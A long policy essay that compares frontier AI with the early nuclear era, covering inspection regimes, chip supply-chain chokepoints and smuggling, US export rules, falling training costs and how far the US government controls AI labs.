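Limits on AI research would be even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that this research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes because it needs relatively few chips and data centres, which are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

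### Three inspections or seven

The country under inspection might reject even a method that worked. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both figures were political rather than scientific judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and the Soviet side also had to weigh the risk of espionage. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty that the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors.

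Daley applies this to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and allow it to be monitored. Labs and cloud companies would keep records that they could not alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask for a controlled visit if they did not match. The agreement would give each country warning but would not limit what either could build. Daley regards this as a weaker bargain than a cap, but perhaps an achievable one.

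Daley cautions against easy optimism, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses. He thinks AI makes this worse, because solving one problem can aggravate another. Better analysis of the records, for example, would detect more violations but also reveal more about the lab's methods. Restricting access to protect secrets leaves some doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusion.

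Daley is right that inspections can expose secrets, and the stakes may be higher than in 1963, because an inspector with access to model weights might be able to copy them. But how much they expose depends on the method. A power meter on the supply cable could show that training was taking place and roughly how much, but would reveal little about how the model worked. Daley himself mentions chips that could attest cryptographically to how they were used without disclosing the training process. Each such method that works in testing would weaken his argument.

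Politics can also change faster than the instruments do. In 1963 Moscow haggled over three visits, but in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles it accepted American inspectors at its missile bases. Daley's condition for an agreement is political, since it requires that neither side expect a short lead in AI to become permanent. A leader who expected that would have little reason to give warning.

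So far the two governments have agreed on much less. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes their September 2026 arrangement, which provides for talks and a way to communicate about incidents. Researchers from both countries, including Shih, Song and colleagues, are working on what might follow. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation. A modest step would be for each government to let the other watch its data centres by satellite and promise not to interfere. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START included similar terms. Such a promise would require no inspectors and expose no model weights, though it would cover only the buildings.

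## Comparing control of uranium with control of AI chips

A government that cannot inspect a rival's data centres may still limit the rival's supply of chips. Horowitz and Kahn doubt this can work for long. In AI Frontiers, they contrast AI, whose technical knowledge people can copy without limit, with nuclear technology, which depends on finite raw materials found in few places. But people can copy bomb designs too, and AI also needs hardware that few can make, so it is fairer to compare AI's technical knowledge with bomb designs and its hardware with nuclear materials.

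### A bomb design from the library

In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, assigned two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon for an imaginary small country using only published sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give away a secret.

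The National Security Archive (2025), which has published declassified records of this "Nth Country Experiment", reports that the team chose the implosion method of the Nagasaki bomb over the simpler design of the Hiroshima bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They finished their draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, later told Dobson that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion.

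Most people could not have done this. Frank ranked all three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and they could use the laboratory's computers. Two reviewers disagreed with some of their calculations, according to the Nuclear Museum, but censors have blacked out so much of the critique that it is hard to judge how serious the objections were. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), adds that designing a bomb on paper is far easier than producing the fissile material, casting the explosives and surviving the assembly.

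The records also put a price on the material. The imaginary country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process uranium and plutonium, at a cost of about $60 million. Fuel and several hundred staff would cost another $10 million a year. A reactor of this kind makes roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat:

*200 megawatts × 250 days × 1 gram ≈ 50 kilograms of plutonium*

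That would be enough for eight bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Three young physicists could produce the design, but making the plutonium required an industrial plant.

By the 1960s, many countries could learn how to design a bomb, but they still needed fissile material, which governments could control. Controls can therefore work even when people can copy the knowledge. In AI, however, people can also copy the finished product.

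### Groves's 97 per cent

The first attempt to control nuclear material began in June 1944, when the United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium ore, mainly from the rich Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, led the effort. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he wanted to control the world market as well as supply his own plants.

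In a secret letter that he sent in December 1945, Groves (1945) estimated how much of the world's uranium the Trust countries controlled. The answer depended heavily on which deposits he counted:

| Uranium counted | Trust countries | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Lower-grade deposits ready for early commercial use | 60% | 40%, in Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits, ten or more years ahead, if cost did not matter | 35% | 65%, in the Soviet Union and Argentina |

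Groves thought the Soviet Union probably could not exploit its poor ores unless it completely disregarded the cost, which Stalin's government was prepared to do.

Groves expected a Soviet bomb to take 20 years, and President Truman thought it would never come, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. In June 1948, 14 months before the Soviet test, Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union would need at least a decade even if it had the complete American blueprints. He pointed out that one enrichment plant alone had required 12,000 construction drawings, War on the Rocks recounts.

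Groves also had a low opinion of Soviet industry, so his mistake was not only about ore. Other forecasts were more accurate. The first American intelligence estimate, in October 1946, put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, though a history published by the CIA notes that the analysts had very little evidence. The US Air Force got the date right, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), which draws on Michael Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn*.

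The attempt to corner uranium failed partly because the Soviet Union had more usable ore than Groves expected. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces the Soviet project to a radium mine in Central Asia and to decades of prospecting led by scientists. After the war, the Soviet Union opened or took over mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Marginal Revolution puts the Soviet share of the world's known reserves at 40 per cent. That share is compatible with Groves's figures for large low-grade deposits, but he did not expect anyone to develop those for ten years or more.

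The Soviet Union also needed little uranium to start. Groves assumed in his letter that an atomic project required a working stock of at least 100 tons. In 1945 a Soviet mission to occupied Germany found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide, which is about 85 per cent uranium. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, reckoned that the find saved about a year. Control of 97 per cent of world output was therefore much less useful than the figure suggests, because a rival could start with an amount that was tiny relative to the world market.

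### Five stages of an AI chip

AI chips come from a much narrower supply chain. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits. A fabrication plant prints them on silicon with lithography machines, which project the pattern using light, and the most advanced of these use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Other plants make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. The shares below are approximate for 2025, and those for memory shift from quarter to quarter.

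| Stage | Main suppliers | Share | Chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Yes, the narrowest |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung, Intel | TSMC about 90% | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | SK Hynix over half, the others about a fifth each | Yes, if South Korea and the US act together |
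| Advanced packaging | TSMC; ASE, Amkor, Intel | TSMC most | Partly, since other firms are adding capacity |
| Chip design | Nvidia; Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia about 60% of computing power | Weak, since many firms can design a chip |

The supply chain for advanced AI chips is more concentrated than the supply of uranium ore ever was. Groves concluded that nobody could gain control of all the world's uranium, whereas a single company makes all the commercial EUV machines used to produce advanced chips. Even Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control compute, because few countries make chips that are powerful enough.

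Chipmaking is more like enriching uranium than mining it. After India's 1974 test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of enrichment and reprocessing equipment. That approach has lasted far longer than the Trust's, but some technology has still got out. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and within about a decade Pakistan could enrich uranium to weapons grade. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries, which makes it much harder to copy than a centrifuge. Even so, Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype, though it had not yet produced a working chip.

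### What Huawei can already make

Horowitz and Kahn call the concentration of the chip supply chain temporary. It probably is, but for now China seems to be falling further behind. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. Memory may therefore be the most useful chokepoint over the next few years, even though three companies make it and only one makes EUV machines.

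David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. Huawei is expected to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the American total. This percentage is lower than Epoch AI's partly because the American total also includes chips from companies other than Nvidia, such as Google.

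Like the uranium outside the Trust's 97 per cent, Huawei's small share of AI chips could still matter. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, Huawei's output this year is equivalent to between 155,000 and 400,000 H100s. That is more than enough to repeat the Grok 3 training run in 100 days, but it would fill only between a seventh and about a third of Colossus 2. A bomb programme needed a roughly fixed amount of uranium, whereas a lab that wants to stay at the frontier needs more compute every year. Chip controls are therefore more promising than the Trust was, provided that their purpose is to keep a rival behind the frontier.

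According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Serving users is an easier first use for these chips than training, because it does not require tens of thousands of them to work in sync. Each Huawei chip used to serve customers can also free an Nvidia chip for training.

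A chokepoint is useful only if the governments that hold it want to use it, and American policy has gone back and forth. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within American export limits, and China imported nearly $18 billion worth before Washington restricted it in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that those chips have as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule from the Commerce Department's export control bureau, then made sales of the stronger H200 possible by having officials judge applications case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse them. Erich Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the government allowed the sales.

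### Smuggled chips

Nvidia long denied that anyone was diverting its most advanced chips to China. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing them. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was his first public acknowledgement. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he also called the supply chain "very complicated", because Nvidia sells to companies that build its chips into computers.

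Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Grunewald reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and that an audit by Nvidia located only about 86,000. Epoch AI estimates that the other 50,000 had the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, nearly enough to train Grok 3 in 100 days.

The case is unproven. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of the chips in other warehouses, without giving a number for those sites. Even so, Nvidia's own controls do not look very effective. NPR reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed then imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

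Trade statistics support this too. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain that way.

Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The median is a third of China's compute but only about 3 per cent of the world's. Like the German uranium oxide, the smuggled chips are a small share of the world's supply but can matter a great deal to the country that receives them.

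### Rented chips and the November rule

Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in other countries, which was generally legal. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

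A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as preventing companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on shipping chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to a company with headquarters in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second:

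*1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip*

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips*

At the 40 per cent efficiency that Berg and Ho assume, 760 H100s would take more than two years to repeat GPT-4's training. The rule therefore covers rentals far too small for frontier training. It also counts the compute in linked data centres together, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading its work across several sites.

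According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It removes an export category for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025. For now, the US government is concentrating on hardware rather than model weights, which people can copy.

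The effects are still mostly forecasts, because data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A 12-month gap would add only three months to China's average lag if each new model still came as close to the frontier as before, because the average age of a company's newest model would rise from three months to six. The lag would grow more if the models themselves were weaker, which is likely if Moonshot has less compute to train them.

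Delays also have causes other than chips. Z.AI missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, partly because American labs have become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers, one of the sources told The Business Times. The new rule could delay the release until 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI has released a smaller model that it says matches models about three to four times its size.

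### Kilograms and moving thresholds

Nuclear inspectors have an easier measure to work with, the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, expects, much as Panda does, that any equivalent for compute will keep changing. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, the November rule's threshold would have to fall from 12 million units to 1.5 million within three years to have the same effect. An equivalent change for plutonium would cut the amount needed for a bomb from 8 kilograms to 1 over the same period.

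Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to stop anyone from training a model that can help make a pathogen has to fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to slow a rival at the frontier can rise because the largest training runs keep growing. A government that wants both needs two thresholds, and the lower one will cover more and more ordinary computing.

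AI chips have many more customers than plutonium. Banks, hospitals, universities and internet companies all have good reasons to buy them, and a restricted chip that reaches China can be sold there legally. Journalists counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces in 2024, according to Epoch AI. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot rented banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

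Some suspicious orders should still be easy to spot. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. A supplier could have noticed the problem by asking where the company planned to run them.

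## Testing whether falling costs will end the concentration

Even if US export controls worked perfectly, developers behind the frontier would need fewer chips each year to match a given model. This is probably the best argument that AI's resemblance to nuclear weapons is temporary. On this view, a handful of labs control only the newest abilities, and they control each one only for a while.

Meanwhile, staying at the frontier is getting more expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. Horowitz and Kahn's prediction that the concentration is temporary could therefore be right about older abilities even if the newest ones remain concentrated.

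### Training a model and running it

A developer pays once to train a model, then pays a much smaller amount for computing each time the model answers. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

The best-known recent estimate of how fast running costs are falling comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a September study for Epoch AI. It found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. Under 18 months later, another OpenAI model scored about the same for 0.04 cents a question. The 13-fold figure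 does not include training costs.

Other measures of running costs show a much slower fall. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted the posted prices of AI models for quality and found that they fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models generate so much more text. The estimates probably differ partly because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu tracks prices across the market. Somebody who wanted a dangerous ability would look for the cheapest model, so the 13-fold figure seems the better guide for short, well-defined questions. For long jobs, Zhu's result is a reason to expect a slower fall.

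Most estimates for training measure compute instead of money. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Berkeley institute where Barnett works, tracked the least compute used to reach each level of ability between 2023 and 2025. That minimum fell 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the levels.

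These numbers are shaky because labs disclose little about their training runs and tune their models for benchmarks. In the discussion of a longer version, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a critic pointed out that the results for single levels ranged from about twofold a year to many thousandfold. Yet the critic's forecast for matching one DeepSeek model implied a fall of nearly 13-fold in a year.

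A small developer may not get the full benefit of falling costs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the measured progress to methods that help more as training runs grow. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a tiny training run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. All the experiments were far smaller than real training runs, so the pattern might not hold at full scale.

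Followers also save a great deal by training on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability for about 3 per cent of the training compute. But followers can save this way only after a leader has trained the stronger model at full cost.

### How long an ability stays out of reach

If the cost of training a model to a given level starts at *C* and falls by a factor of *k* each year, it will be *C/kᵗ* after *t* years. A follower with budget *B* can afford it once the two are equal:

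*t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(k)*

If a model costs $1 billion to train today, a follower with $10 million must wait for the cost to fall 100-fold. If the cost falls 3-fold each year (*k* = 3), the wait is ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.2 years. If it falls 13-fold each year (*k* = 13), the wait is ln(100) ÷ ln(13), or about 1.8 years.

Both values of *k* are illustrations, and 13 comes from the cost of running models. It is not absurd for training, though, because multiplying Epoch AI's tenfold yearly fall in compute by the 30 per cent yearly improvement in hardware that Berg and Ho assumed also gives 13. The recent rise in computer prices would lower that figure.

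| Yearly fall, *k* | Where the value comes from | Wait with $10 million | Wait with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range for training compute | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| 3 | Slow illustration | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess for training compute | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 13 | Fast illustration | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's range for training compute | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

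Uncertainty about *k* matters more than uncertainty about the follower's budget. At Epoch AI's best guess for *k*, cutting the budget to a tenth adds only one year to the wait. The formula also assumes that *k* is constant, which may be too simple. Roodman and Bye found that running costs fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If training costs follow the same pattern, followers with very small budgets will wait longer than the table shows.

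The formula describes an ability that exists today, but new abilities start at a higher price. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) presents a scenario in which the cost of a frontier training run rises from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion or $38 billion in 2030, roughly doubling each year. Each doubling adds ln(2) ÷ ln(*k*) years to the wait, which is about three months at *k* = 13 and seven and a half months at *k* = 3. A follower whose budget never grows can therefore afford every ability eventually but still falls further behind the frontier every year.

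In the same scenario, matching the previous frontier today costs about a fortieth as much as a frontier run, and by 2030 it costs only around $5 million. Followers do this by training an open-weight model further. As long as somebody keeps publishing expensive models, this is much quicker than waiting for training costs to fall, because open-weight models already trail the frontier by months. The waits in the table matter mainly for abilities that every leading lab keeps to itself.

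### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how falling costs can spread abilities and still leave the leaders in front. In their model, a developer's investment *i* buys an amount of compute that depends on hardware prices (*f*ₕ), and that compute buys a level of performance *p* that depends on the algorithms (*f*ₐ):

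*p = f*ₐ*(f*ₕ*(i))*

As hardware and algorithms improve, more developers can afford any given level of performance. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same improvements let every developer reach a higher level with the same money, which they call the performance effect. A large investor therefore gets a new ability first, then a mid-sized company, then an individual, and by then the large investor has something better.

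Their examples suggest that the access effect was already strong before ChatGPT. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall in four years, or *k* of about 3.8. The performance effect also shows in running costs. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because those companies' own models keep getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

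How much a lead is worth depends on whether performance has a ceiling. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a developer on a fixed budget with one whose spending keeps growing. Better hardware and algorithms multiply the first developer's effective compute by *a* each year, and extra spending raises the second's multiplier to *b*. They call a measure of performance *P* "meek" if the gap between the two eventually closes:

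*P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows, for every b > a > 1*

Here *C₀* is the compute both start with. Any measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark scored out of 100, passes this test, because both developers end up close to the limit. If performance instead rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap is *t* × ln(*b/a*) and grows forever.

The same gap in ability between two models can look small or large depending on the measure. Suppose one model gets 1 per cent of the steps in a job wrong and another gets 0.5 per cent wrong. On a test of single steps, they score almost the same, 99 and 99.5 per cent. On a job of 100 steps in which any error is fatal, the weaker model succeeds 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and the stronger one 61 per cent. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the compute, so such a lead is expensive to get and hard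 for a poorer rival to close.

For dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability, such as help with making a pathogen, the access effect is what counts, and concentration only delays them. Pilz and colleagues want governments and leading labs to use that delay to build defences, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They expect this to work less well in biology, where attack may be much easier than defence. Some biological tools never needed much compute to train. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth as much as GPT-3.

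When the danger comes from a lead over rivals, the performance effect keeps the concentration going. Pilz and colleagues note that even a tiny advantage can bring large rewards in a contest that only one side can win. This part of the resemblance to the early nuclear years will last as long as the leaders can outspend everyone else and more compute keeps producing better models.

Either condition could fail. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's total compute spending has been quadrupling each year and is now close to $40 billion a year. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about $2.5 trillion, nearly 8 per cent of today's American GDP, so the growth has to slow soon. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers, raise the possibility that high-end chips will stop being the constraint because ever larger training runs fail to bring the expected gains, a fear they attribute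 to Ilya Sutskever. If either happens, richer followers could catch up with the frontier itself.

### What cheaper enrichment did to the number of nuclear states

Enriching uranium became much cheaper too. The diffusion plants of the 1940s pumped uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times. Centrifuges, which spin the gas to separate the heavier molecules from the lighter ones, cut the electricity needed fiftyfold, but this took roughly three decades. At Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year, the compute needed to match a given model falls fiftyfold in 20 months.

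Governments tried to keep the better method, the centrifuge, secret. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, and in the late 1950s he rebuilt his design at the University of Virginia. In 1960 West Germany and the Netherlands classified their centrifuge research at Washington's request. The secrets lasted about 15 years, until A. Q. Khan took Dutch designs home to Pakistan. Barnett proposes similar restrictions on some AI research, arguing that governments would probably need them to hold back progress for more than a few months.

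From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received drawings of a bomb. Yet the number of nuclear states has risen more slowly since 1964 than before. Five states got the bomb in the 19 years to 1964, about one every four years. Five more, counting South Africa, have built one in the 62 years since, about one every 12 years. If cost and know-how had been the main obstacles, the number should have risen quickly. Pakistan is the only country whose first bombs used uranium from centrifuges. North Korea had already made plutonium when it bought from Khan's network.

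Cost and difficulty still held some countries back. Libya had oil money but never got a centrifuge plant running, and it gave up its programme in December 2003, two months after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts. One cannot neatly separate cost from politics, because treaties and export controls worked partly by keeping the price up. A state that could not buy the equipment openly had to make it or pay smugglers.

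Among richer countries, though, cost explains very little about who has the bomb. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil have all paid for centrifuge plants, the hardest part of a weapons programme, yet none has a bomb. The first three rely on American protection, and all four have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil and Argentina agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites. In 1976, South Korea gave in to American pressure and dropped a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant. Politics seems to have been the main reason that states able to build weapons did not, while cost and lack of skill mattered more for the rest.

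Frontier AI has very little of that political restraint. No treaty forbids a country to train a leading model, and governments mostly encourage their companies to try. American allies could rely on American models as Japan relies on American weapons, but *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites satellite navigation as a reason to doubt that they will. The United States let the whole world use GPS but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their alternatives to GPS, far more than it costs to match a year-old AI model.

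## Tracing how far the state has taken charge

The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute, but this gives their governments control over frontier AI only if they can direct the companies that build it. Klyman and Piliero see a clear contrast between AI, where companies lead, and nuclear weapons, where governments led. They are right that companies pay for frontier AI, and they were mostly right that companies also make the decisions until June 2026, when the US government forced a leading model off the market three days after its release.

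### Contractors and the law of 1946

Private companies did much of the work of the Manhattan Project. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the project but had few people who knew how to build or run chemical plants. DuPont designed, built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak, operated the Y-12 plant, which separated uranium isotopes with magnets, and Union Carbide operated the K-25 diffusion plant. The University of California managed Los Alamos under contract.

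The government, not the companies, decided what to build, paid for it, owned the plants and took all their output. It could also call on resources that no company had. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent more than 13,000 tonnes of silver for Y-12's magnets.

DuPont took on Hanford reluctantly, because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. It left in 1946, and General Electric took over. Tennessee Eastman left Y-12 the next year. The programme continued after both departures because the government owned the plants. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped working for the government today, it would keep its models and researchers.

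Congress made the government's control permanent in the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act moved the programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which became the sole owner of the country's fissile material and of nearly every plant that could produce it. It also barred patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or weapons.

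The Act also made some information secret automatically, without the usual decision by an official. All data on designing weapons or producing fissile material counted as "restricted data" from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it, until the commission released it. Anyone who disclosed it in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

Congress later relaxed the monopoly, letting companies own reactors under licence from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964, but weapons stayed with the state. No AI law gives the government nearly as much control as the 1946 Act did. An equivalent would give the government ownership of all frontier model weights and make a graduate student's new training method secret as soon as she worked it out.

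### Six rungs

"State involvement" can mean anything from buying a subscription to owning a laboratory, so it helps to separate the degrees.

| Rung | What the state does | Evidence that it has got there |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buys access to models | A contract |
| Tester | Examines models for dangerous abilities | Access before release |
| Security partner | Helps to protect weights, staff and data centres | Staff vetting, shared intelligence |
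| Gatekeeper of release | Decides whether a lab may release a model, and to whom | It stops or delays a release against the lab's wishes |
| Director | Decides what a lab trains, and with which chips | Its orders or money determine the lab's main training runs |
| Owner | Holds the lab or its weights | A controlling stake, or a law like that of 1946 |

A government can skip levels of control, as the United States did when it went in about two years from paying for a few uranium experiments to directing an industry. It can also take a high level of control only briefly, or over only one lab.

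### Buying, testing and guarding

In June 2024 Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency (NSA) until that February, joined OpenAI's board. A former official brings a board advice and contacts, but his seat gives the government no vote. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a Commerce Department institute, now called CAISI, test their models before release.

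The Pentagon became a significant customer in the summer of 2025, when it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026) dates Anthropic's contract to July. The four contracts total at most $800 million, about 0.1 per cent of what the four biggest cloud companies are investing this year. Anthropic's full $200 million, even if paid in a single year, would be only 0.3 per cent of its annual sales at their present rate. By contrast, the US government was the only customer for DuPont's work at Hanford and paid for all of it.

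Military use has grown since then. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In June 2026 President Trump told the Energy Secretary to use the Genesis Mission, the research platform he had ordered in November 2025, to develop AI for national security missions.

That instruction is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to set up security partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The help could include vetting staff, sharing intelligence on threats and improving the security of data centres. Labs can decline it, whereas the Manhattan Project made all these measures compulsory, using Army guards and security officers.

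Testing has spread too, and is also voluntary. Hale (2026) reports in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that by late June 2026 OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for government review, and the White House was pressing Meta to join them.

### The order of 12 June

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could reportedly find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model widely. That claim soon looked doubtful, because the White House told Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*.

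The administration still seemed unwilling to create formal rules. It invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order on 21 May, then dropped the plan after a few last-minute calls, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. They stress that even the draft order disclaimed any mandatory authority.

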